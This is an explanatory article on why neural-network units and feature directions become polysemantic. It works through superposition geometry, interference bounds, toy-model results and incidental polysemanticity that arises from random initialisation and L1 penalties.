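# Implementation artefacts in neural networks: why words, numbers and other concepts become entangled by accident

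## What is an implementation artefact in a neural network?

An implementation artefact is an association inside a neural network that comes from how people built, trained or measured the network, not from the meaning of the things it joins. For example, one unit in an image classifier might become active for photographs of both dogs and aeroplanes, which have almost nothing in common. The classifier may well label both correctly, but changing that unit, for example by switching it off, can affect how the network handles both.

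Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, call such units polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One unit was active for lipstick and wild boars, and another for hedge mazes and toy terriers. The network may have discovered a link between lipstick and boars, but the link could also be an accident of the network's construction or a product of the investigators' method.

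### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. Each entry in a layer's list is the output of one neuron. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the result. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs are good enough, without anyone deciding what each neuron computes.

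Multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is (1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 11. If the lists represent arrows of length one, their dot product measures how closely the arrows' directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' outputs for one input. If the layer has two neurons, the vector is a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. If it has 4,096 neurons, the space has 4,096 axes, but the arithmetic is the same. Language models work this way too. They read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits treated as single units, and they start by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding.

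A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French". The word is slippery. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, admits to having no good definition and to knowing of none in the literature, while *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses "concept" for the property and keeps "feature" for the activation vector. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, keep the property and its trace in the network apart. The trace is the feature direction, the vector along which a layer writes the feature. If the features of an input have the values f₁, f₂ and so on, and their directions are w₁, w₂ and so on, then the activation vector is

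h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

To read a feature back, one can take the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

This is a useful simplification, but the length of an activation vector can matter as well as its direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) took the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer of an image classifier and made them larger without changing their direction. The network then labelled the picture a cheetah.

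### Three places an association can come from

Training data is the most familiar source. A network can link two things because they appear together in its training photographs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had a program alter an image step by step to raise the activity of a classifier's "fishing reel" neuron. When the starting image showed a fish, the program drew more fish and no reels. The most likely reason is that some of the training photographs of reels also show fish, although an object doesn't need a fish beside it to be a reel. The dog-and-aeroplane neuron might have a similar explanation if the training photographs happened to include many airport sniffer dogs.

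A network can also form associations that don't come from its training data. A layer has a fixed number of dimensions, and if it represents more features than that, some feature directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. One neuron may also, by chance, start out slightly responsive to both dogs and aeroplanes. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training can strengthen such an overlap even when the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Engineers' decisions before training can also entangle features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identifies the splitting of words into tokens as one cause of mixed activations, because the meaning of each piece depends on context.

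Some associations exist only in the measurement. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. On a collection of film reviews with two classes, more than 60% of these top neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, were common to both. But the classes are favourable and unfavourable reviews, which share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so a neuron that responded only to talk about films would count as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar confusion over words with several senses. A neuron that fires on "bank" in a passage about rivers and again in one about loans appears to mix two concepts, but it may only be detecting the word.

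One way to tell the sources apart is to ask what would have to change for the association to disappear. For the fish and the reel, the photographs would have to change. A second network trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights should learn much the same association, whereas an association due to chance in the starting weights should usually not reappear. A shortage of dimensions should cause overlap in every run, but not necessarily between the same concepts. An association that came from the measurement should disappear when somebody measures the same network differently.

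Real cases can have more than one source. For example, the research laboratory Transluce reported that neurons for Bible verses affected whether a language model judged 9.8 or 9.11 to be larger, and it takes some work to determine how much of that effect comes from the data and how much from the network.

### A neuron can mix features that do not overlap

The dog and aeroplane feature directions need not overlap just because one neuron responds to both. A layer with only two neurons is enough to show why.

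If the dog direction is (1, 0) and the aeroplane direction is (0, 1), a dog activates only the first neuron and an aeroplane only the second. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the dog direction to (0.71, 0.71) and the aeroplane direction to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron is now polysemantic, with the same activation of 0.71 for a dog and an aeroplane.

Yet the dot product of the two directions is (0.71 × −0.71) + (0.71 × 0.71) = 0, so they are still at right angles. For a picture with both a dog and an aeroplane, the activation vector is the sum of the two directions, (0, 1.41). Its dot product with each direction is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1 after rounding. For a picture with only a dog, the dot products are 1 with the dog direction and 0 with the aeroplane direction. Each feature can therefore be read correctly whether or not the other is present. Shi and colleagues use this rotation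 to argue that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system. But dot products between feature directions stay the same however one rotates the space, so their definition of superposition refers to directions rather than neurons.

The two directions can also really overlap. If the dog direction stays at (1, 0) and the aeroplane direction is (0.6, 0.8), the first neuron still responds to both, but the dot product of the directions is now 0.6. Reading along the dog direction therefore gives 0.6 for a picture that contains an aeroplane and no dog. Researchers call this false signal interference. With two features in two dimensions, reading along (1, −0.75) instead cancels the aeroplane and keeps the dog. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of such corrections can cancel all the interference at once. Somebody who knows only that the neuron fires for dogs and for aeroplanes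 cannot tell which of the two arrangements the layer has.

The choice of coordinates is completely free only where no operation, such as a ReLU, acts on the neurons one at a time. I would therefore use harmless rotation to explain mixed neurons in fewer cases than *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* does, which presents polysemanticity in general as a consequence of this freedom.

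A ReLU applied to the rotated layer sets negative values to zero. An aeroplane then gives (0, 0.71), which is no longer at right angles to the dog's (0.71, 0.71). Worse, a picture with both a dog and an aeroplane gives (0, 1.41), and so does a picture with no dog and an aeroplane signal twice as strong. Later layers cannot distinguish these two pictures, whereas the unrotated layer gives them different values.

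Training therefore somewhat favours lining features up with neurons in such a layer, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes as having a privileged basis. This incentive may be weak, because the confusion in the example arises only when a dog and an aeroplane appear together. The LessWrong post points out that for rare features this happens so seldom that random noise in training may outweigh the incentive. Other parts of a network have no privileged basis. One is the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The residual stream is a shared running vector that the layers read from and add to. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, note that one should expect mixed axes there, with or without superposition.

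### How researchers came across mixed neurons

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. For about a century, their dominant view was the neuron doctrine, which holds that the way to understand a nervous system is to find out what individual neurons respond to and how they work together in circuits. Its successes include the discovery of cells in the visual cortex that detect edges, and of a neuron in a human brain that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her printed name. But many other neurons fit no single description, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. They do not generally regard it as a fault, and Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that it is important in complex cognitive tasks.

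Black and colleagues trace the idea that one neuron in an artificial network might respond to several features back to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. The earliest concrete example they found in machine learning is in the supplement to the 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. For a given neuron, Nguyen's team took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most, sorted them into ten clusters, and used an average image from each cluster as the starting point for generating a picture that would activate the neuron strongly. For one neuron, the result looked like a turtle with goggles whatever the starting point. The photographs that activated it showed turtles, scuba divers and sharks, which suggests "something underwater", but also bells, human faces and trucks.

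The researchers could not determine what the neuron detected. It might truly mix several concepts. It might instead respond to a round outline vaguely like a pair of goggles, which most of the images contain, and so not be mixed at all. Or the clusters might be impure, in which case the method caused some of the mixing. Two techniques for marking the pixels responsible for its response did not settle the question, because one gave noisy pictures and the other highlighted the outlines of very different objects.

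A year later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) gave a clearer case in *Feature Visualization*. They generated several images for the same neuron and rewarded the images for differing from one another. For one neuron this produced various kinds of ball, which is a coherent idea, but for another it produced cats, foxes and car bodies. Generated images are better than collected photographs for separating what makes a neuron fire from what merely tends to be in the picture at the time. However, *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that rewarding difference can itself bring in unrelated objects. Its appendix therefore advises checking against real photographs, and puts the first neurons with several unrelated triggers at layer 4d, in the later part of the network.

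If neurons are the wrong units, other directions in activation space might be better ones. Early evidence was mixed. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons, which is broadly consistent with both results. This is roughly what we would expect if training aligns features with neurons to some extent, but far from completely.

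Mixed neurons soon turned up in language models as well. Black and colleagues show one in GPT-2 Medium that reacts to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". Counting them is harder. The LessWrong post cites an attempt in which GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of the rest may have a simple meaning that GPT-4 missed, so the figure doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic, but it does suggest that few neurons have one short, accurate description.

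## Why do unrelated concepts overlap when a layer has too few dimensions?

When features outnumber a layer's dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap, and the overlap causes interference. Storing the extra features helps the network only if the interference does less harm than leaving them out. The geometry doesn't determine which features overlap, so the directions for unrelated concepts, such as dogs and aeroplanes, can overlap.

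### How much interference is unavoidable

Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents d features, where d is larger than m. The feature directions w₁, w₂ and so on, written side by side as columns, form a table of numbers W with m rows and d columns. The activation vector is then h = Wf, where f is the list of feature values for an input. This is the sum of directions given earlier, written more compactly.

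To read feature i, take the dot product of h with its direction:

wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

If every direction has length one, the first term is fᵢ, the value we want. The remaining terms are interference. Every other feature in the input adds its value multiplied by its overlap with feature i.

Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap, based on older mathematics. To get the total, square each overlap, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, and add up the squares over all pairs (counting dog–aeroplane and aeroplane–dog separately). For directions of length one, the total is at least

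d(d − m)/m

One way to prove this uses the rows of W. The squared dot products of every column with every column, including itself, have the same total as those of every row with every row, because both calculations add up the same products in a different order. A row's dot product with itself is its squared length. The m squared row lengths add up to d, because their sum is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, and each of the d columns contributes 1. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal d/m, which gives d²/m. The squared dot products between different rows can't be negative, so the full total is at least d²/m. The columns' dot products with themselves contribute d to this total, so the squared dot products between different columns add up to at least d²/m − d, or d(d − m)/m.

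We can check the formula with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5, which squares to 0.25, so the six ordered pairs total 1.5. The formula also gives 3 × (3 − 2)/2 = 1.5. No other arrangement of three directions in a plane has less total overlap.

In a wide layer, each overlap can be tiny. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound gives a typical overlap of about 0.015. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that the number of almost perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. But small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength, the interference is typically around 0.15 when their contributions have random signs, and could reach 1.5 when they all have the same sign.

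The bound also doesn't determine how the overlap is distributed. Take four features (dog, aeroplane, violin and boat) in two dimensions, where the minimum total is 4. Two arrangements reach this minimum. In the first, the dog and the aeroplane point in opposite directions along one axis, and the violin and the boat point in opposite directions along the other, so each feature overlaps completely with one partner and not at all with the other two. In the second, the four directions are spaced at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, so each feature overlaps partly with two others. In either arrangement, swapping the aeroplane and the violin changes which features overlap but not the total. A shortage of dimensions therefore explains why there has to be overlap, but not which features overlap with each other.

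Corrected readout directions, like (1, −0.75) in the earlier example, can cancel only part of this interference. For uncorrelated features that each have a variance of one, Shi and colleagues show that the total expected squared error of any linear readout is at least d − m. For the three directions in a plane, this minimum is 1, compared with 1.5 without the correction. To do better, the network needs a nonlinear operation and features that are usually absent.

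### Why rare features can share cheaply

Researchers call a feature sparse if it is absent from most inputs. Most concepts are sparse. For example, few pictures contain a violin, and few sentences are about marine biology.

Suppose a layer has one dimension but must represent two features, dog and aeroplane, each either absent (0) or present (1). A dog adds 1 to the activation and an aeroplane subtracts 1. The two directions are opposites, so they overlap as much as two directions can. Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout captures only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

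A ReLU works much better, because the network can read the dog as ReLU(h) and the aeroplane as ReLU(−h). An aeroplane on its own gives h = −1, so the dog readout is correctly zero. The scheme fails only when a picture contains both, because the two signals cancel and both readouts are zero.

If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 10,000, and a network that uses one dimension for both makes two mistakes on that picture. If it reserves the dimension for dogs and always outputs "no aeroplane", it makes one mistake in every 100 pictures, which is 50 times as many. In general, sharing the dimension causes an average of 2p² mistakes per picture, compared with p for reserving it, where p is the probability that each feature is present. Sharing therefore causes fewer mistakes whenever p is below one half.

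A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a named property from the activations, would get a mediocre score for aeroplanes. A researcher might conclude that the layer barely represents them, although a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly.

The three directions at 120 degrees work in a similar way. If one feature is present with value 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes both false signals. If two are present with value 1, their readouts fall to 0.5 each, so the network still detects both. If all three are present equally, the directions add up to zero. This leaves the layer in the same state as an empty input, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two inputs.

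Some false signals are positive, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove those. When five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, like the corners of a pentagon, neighbours have an overlap of 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 before applying the ReLU, which removes the false signal from a single neighbour but also reduces a true signal from 1 to 0.69. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur and how much accuracy matters.

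### What small networks learn

These arrangements are possible, but training might not find them. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report from Anthropic and Harvard, tested this with very small networks and artificial data. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reproduce all five through a ReLU. The features differed in importance, meaning that errors on some counted more than errors on others.

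When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The report called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

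Features that occur often can also become tangled. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation, contributed by Tom McGrath as a comment on the 2022 report, in which a network has one dimension for two independent features. If both features are important and often present, the network may give them the same weight of about 0.71. It then outputs half their sum as its estimate of each, so it can't distinguish one from the other.

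In the same year, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when sharing is the best use of a dimension. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / the sum, over every feature j including i, of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in a pair of opposites has 1/2, each in a triangle has 2/3, and each in a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, m.

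Their network had to compute a weighted sum of squared features, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² and so on, where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It had fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squared a mixture of its inputs. Squaring a mixture of dog and aeroplane produces a term for dog times aeroplane, which the correct answer doesn't contain. Scherlis and colleagues call the results "hallucinated correlations". For independent features with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the expected squared error is

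(k − 1) × the sum of (wᵢ·wᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 × the sum of squared overlaps

The first part is the error in the features' own contributions, and the second is the total overlap from the bound above. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its variance. It is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. As k rises, errors in the true contributions count for more while overlap counts the same, so it becomes worthwhile to accept some false associations to represent more features.

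In this model, if the kurtosis is 3 or lower, the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of middling importance share dimensions. Rarity raises kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

The range of importance over which features share a dimension also widens quickly as p falls. At p = 0.5, a feature shares only if it has at least 77% of the importance it would need to get a dimension to itself. At p = 0.01, it needs only about 1% of that importance.

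The exact threshold applies only to this model, which has independent features and squaring neurons. Simulations with other activation functions, including ReLU, showed the same general pattern, in which a common feature gets its own dimension or none and rare features share. How the sharing features were grouped varied more. The network from the 2022 Anthropic report tended to form small groups, such as pairs of opposites, that don't interfere with one another. The squaring network put all its shared features into one large group, so each neuron mixed many of them. The number of concepts that become entangled can therefore depend on the network's design, even when the concepts are unrelated in the data.

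### Which concepts end up together

The features in those experiments were mostly independent, so nothing in the data favoured pairing a feature with one partner over another. But some real concepts often occur together, and others hardly ever do.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, a network packs together features such as marine biology and abstract algebra because they almost never occur in the same text. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Incidental interference differs from incidental polysemanticity, in which features come to share a neuron even though there are enough neurons for all of them.

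One illustration places rock, paper and scissors in a triangle on a plane, with heads and tails as opposites on a separate axis. Five features then fit into three dimensions, with no interference between the two games. The triangle reflects the relation between the three hand signs. But toy networks also form triangles from independent features, so we can't infer from the shape alone that three features are related.

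A more direct test is to train the same network repeatedly from different seeds (the numbers that set its random starting weights) and check whether the same features overlap each time. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

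The researchers varied whether evidence for different classes appeared together. In one version, evidence for each class appeared independently. In another, the classes came in pairs, and evidence for one always appeared with evidence for the other. In the third, which they call global, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together. They trained ten networks for each version and measured the overlap between every pair of class directions in each network. They then calculated how strongly these overlaps correlated between networks, for all 45 pairs of networks in each version. A correlation of 1 would mean that the classes overlap in the same pattern in both networks, and 0 that the patterns are unrelated.

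| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With independent inputs, the overlaps between classes in one network were a poor predictor of those in another. The correlation was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The networks were still more than 95% accurate, so very different sets of accidental overlaps worked about equally well. With the ring, the data largely determined which classes overlapped, and the correlation was 0.88, which accounts for about 77% of the variation.

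The paired version helps to explain why unrelated concepts become entangled. The networks tended to put the two members of a pair at right angles, which keeps them from interfering when they appear together. The unavoidable overlap was then between unrelated classes, and which of these overlapped varied from seed to seed.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), a study by largely the same team, found that correlated features can move together as well as apart, because interference between them can be useful. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained a network to compress and reproduce these lists. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions. When both words are in a passage, the false signal from "December" strengthens the true signal for "Christmas".

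Words connected with the Beatles are too rare to get nearly separate dimensions, and the network could hardly reproduce one of them when it was presented alone. In real passages it did much better, capturing more than half of the variation in "Beatles" and in the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", because the network partly inferred the word from them. When similar surrounding words appear without the word itself, the ReLU and a negative constant suppress the false signal.

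The difference between the two studies probably comes from the task. A network that decides which of two classes has more evidence has to keep them apart, because overlap makes the comparison less accurate. A network that reproduces a list of words can treat one word as evidence for another. A language model has to do both kinds of task, so we should expect to find both arrangements in it.

The number of dimensions also affects how features are arranged. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks kept the ring, with neighbouring features close together. With six to ten dimensions, a network with a ReLU instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the ring disappeared. In the Wikipedia networks, the directions for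 the months also moved towards right angles as the layer grew, but those for Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern at the same width.

Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, also favours overlap between related features. If a network uses a ReLU to remove interference, each feature direction needs a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly d. If it uses correlations instead, the total can be as low as m. In the Wikipedia experiment, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a layer of 800. Adding weight decay brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions, with the same text. So even a sensible overlap, such as that between "December" and "Christmas", depends partly on the network's design and training.

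Closeness between vectors isn't always a sign of superposition, though. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction of one American city from another. The cities' vectors formed a map of the United States, even though every pair of cities appeared together equally often. The network had learned two features, roughly longitude and latitude. Nearby cities had close vectors because their values for both features were similar, not because the layer had too few dimensions.

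In image classifiers, the same classes can overlap fairly consistently across training runs. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on four sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output and five random seeds for each setting. The correlation between the overlap patterns of different seeds ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. An overlap that reappears in every run may therefore still result from a shortage of dimensions, with the data determining which concepts overlap.

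This stability disappeared when the researchers started from a network already trained on about 14 million photographs. They adapted it to one of the sets, which has ten classes, and added the same kind of narrow layer. The class directions were now about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the earlier agreement to mistakes that the weaker networks shared, since classes that are hard to tell apart end up close together. The stronger network classified nearly every picture correctly, so there were hardly any shared mistakes to determine the order, and it depended instead on the random starting weights.

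## Why do unrelated concepts share a neuron when there are neurons to spare?

A layer with a dimension for every feature does not need superposition, but its features may still share neurons. Before training, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron, so the features for dogs and aeroplanes may by chance have their largest weights on the same neuron. If training enlarges each feature's largest weight, that neuron can end up representing both while other neurons represent nothing.

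In a preliminary report on LessWrong, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues worked out how often unrelated concepts share a neuron in a small network with neurons to spare. They call the effect incidental because it comes from the random starting weights and the course of training, and the network could do its task equally well without it.

### A network with room for every feature

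The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. There are n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. An input x is a list with one entry per feature. In training, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so a picture can show a dog or an aeroplane but never both. The output is

ReLU(WWᵀx)

W is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron (the other way round from the earlier formulas). Row Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and its entry Wᵢₖ is that feature's weight on neuron k. Multiplying x by Wᵀ gives the neurons' activations, and multiplying the activations by W gives their dot product with each feature's direction. When only feature i is present, the activation vector is Wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The ReLU acts only on the outputs, so a neuron's activation can be negative.

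To reproduce every input perfectly, each direction needs a length of one, and no two directions can have a positive dot product. The obvious solution is one neuron per feature, but the dog and the aeroplane could also share a neuron with opposite weights of 1 and −1, as in the previous section. This time, the layer would have an unused neuron that could have represented the aeroplane.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what its designers asked for. In this network the loss is the sum, over every feature i, of

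(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² + the sum, over every other feature j, of ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ × the sum of the absolute values of the weights in Wᵢ

The last part is an L1 penalty, which raises the loss as activity increases. Its strength, λ, is small, because a large penalty would remove every weight at the start. The separate and shared solutions have exactly the same loss, so once training has reached a shared solution, switching to a separate one would not lower the loss.

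### How a feature ends up on one neuron

Training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. Apart from a factor of 4, which only rescales λ and the speed of training, Wᵢ changes at the rate

(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)Wᵢ − the sum, over every other feature j, of ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

*Incidental polysemanticity* treats the three terms as forces. Feature benefit lengthens a direction until its length is one. Interference turns a direction away from any other with which it has a positive dot product. Regularisation, which comes from the penalty, moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed.

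Leave interference aside for a moment. Feature benefit increases each weight in proportion to its size, while regularisation subtracts the same amount from large and small weights alike. The two are equal when the absolute value of a weight is

θ = λ/(1 − Wᵢ·Wᵢ)

Weights above this threshold grow and weights below it shrink. As small weights disappear, the direction's length gets closer to one, the denominator shrinks and the threshold rises. Once the length has roughly settled, the threshold θ is close to the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. This is an average of the sizes of the remaining weights, with larger weights counting for more. Unless the remaining weights are exactly tied in size, at least one is always below the threshold until only one is left.

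For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45 on three neurons. The threshold is about 0.59, so the largest weight grows and the other two shrink. The gaps between the weights widen by the same factor, so when the smallest reaches zero, the others are at about 0.93 and 0.37. The threshold is then about 0.77, so the weight of 0.37 also shrinks to zero, leaving a single weight of nearly 1.

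The same thing happens with thousands of neurons. With 4,096, a typical starting weight is only about 0.016, but training widens the lead of whichever weight happens to be largest. Researchers call this a winner-take-all dynamic. The number of neurons with nonzero weights for the feature falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where λ is the strength of the penalty and t is training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. A weaker penalty therefore slows the process but still leaves one neuron per feature.

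Interference can change which neuron comes to represent a feature. Early in training, each feature's direction is spread over all the neurons, and most dot products between directions are close to zero. The post argues that feature benefit outweighs interference at this stage if there are at least as many neurons as features. The argument is informal and compares only orders of magnitude. It is weakest when the numbers of neurons and features are close, because the two forces can then be similar in size.

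Later, when each feature has weights on only a few neurons, two features may share just one neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature produces a false signal for the other. This interference reduces both weights, usually the smaller one faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the pressure is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 on the larger and 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 on the smaller. One or both soon fall to zero, and a feature that loses its weight there ends up on another neuron. The post calls this a malign collision.

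If the weights have opposite signs, the dot product is negative, so the ReLU removes the false signal caused by interference. In this benign collision, both features can share the neuron permanently, which makes it polysemantic.

### How many shared neurons to expect

Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, because the second is equally likely to match any of the m neurons. Their signs are opposite half the time, so the probability of a benign collision is 1/2m. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

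n(n − 1)/2 × 1/2m ≈ n²/4m

The calculation resembles the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Pairs of features also far outnumber the features themselves.

Three or more features can start on the same neuron, so this count may look unreliable when m is close to n, but counting places instead of pairs gives the same result. Each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so m neurons have 2m places. If n features are assigned to these places at random, each place is filled with probability n/2m. The probability that both places on a neuron are filled is about n²/4m², and multiplying by m neurons gives n²/4m.

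For 256 features, the formula predicts:

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of neurons | Share of features on a polysemantic neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |

So with one neuron per feature, half the features should share a neuron, and a quarter of the neurons should represent nothing. Even with 16 neurons per feature, about four neurons should be polysemantic. The expected number falls to one only at 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

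The team trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, m, and the predicted constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every weight ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the features had settled on single neurons. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, especially as the team had no full theory of all three forces together and had to ignore interference to derive how weights shrink.

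### What if both features appear at once?

A reader commenting on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on no two features appearing in the same input. The reader predicted that if each feature appeared independently and often enough, long training would greatly reduce polysemanticity, probably to zero. Lecomte replied that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely in practice, and that he expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. He agreed that somebody should measure the effect. The reader found this plausible but still wanted an experiment that varied how often features appeared together, which the post's experiments didn't do.

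The objection is right that the best solution is to give each feature its own neuron. A neuron that represents dogs and aeroplanes as opposites fails on a picture that shows both. That failure can be worth accepting when dimensions are scarce, but here the network has an unused neuron, so separating the features would reduce the loss.

But training may not find the better solution. After a picture containing both features, training corrects the weights by a combination of existing feature directions. If all of those directions have zero weight on the unused neuron, the correction can't move either feature there. Pictures containing both features therefore have to separate them before their weights on other neurons disappear.

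The equations give a rough idea of when it would. Suppose p is the probability that the second feature is present when the first is. In a benign collision, occasional co-occurrence pushes the features apart much as in a malign one, but with about p times the force. The other weights disappear at a rate of about λ. Chance collisions should therefore usually survive if p is far below λ, and training should usually separate the features if p is far above it. If this is correct, the rarity of co-occurrence isn't enough to support Lecomte's reply, because even rare co-occurrence can separate the features if the winner-take-all process is slow enough.

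Concepts that often occur together can also be more likely to share a unit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In its theoretical model, polysemanticity results from features often being present together, even if they coincide no more often than chance would predict. A sparse autoencoder has to be accurate while using few units, so it can reduce activity by representing both features with one unit. The prediction that spare neurons prevent sharing is therefore more plausible when accuracy matters much more than the penalty on activity.

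### Does it need the L1 penalty?

The same reader asked why the post needed a penalty, since a benign collision does the network no harm with or without one. The reader expected every neuron to be highly polysemantic if there were no penalty. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would then have some weight for every feature, but argued that this would mean little, because one could rotate all the directions together without changing the loss. The penalty gives the layer a privileged basis, which makes it meaningful to ask how many features one neuron represents.

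This limits how far the result applies, because few ordinary networks have an L1 penalty on their activations. In a later workshop paper, however, Lecomte et al. report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. A possible reason comes from *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken et al., 2023), which shares an author, Schaeffer, with Lecomte et al.'s paper. Bricken et al. found that training a network to cope with random noise has the same effect as adding three terms to its loss, and leads to sparse activity. Noise may therefore act partly like the L1 penalty, concentrating features on a few neurons even when the network isn't explicitly trained to be sparse.

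The negative activations are a more serious limitation. Many networks apply a ReLU to their hidden neurons as well, which would turn the aeroplane's activation of −1 into 0, so later layers couldn't detect the aeroplane from that neuron. The model therefore doesn't directly explain why a neuron would be active for both dogs and aeroplanes.

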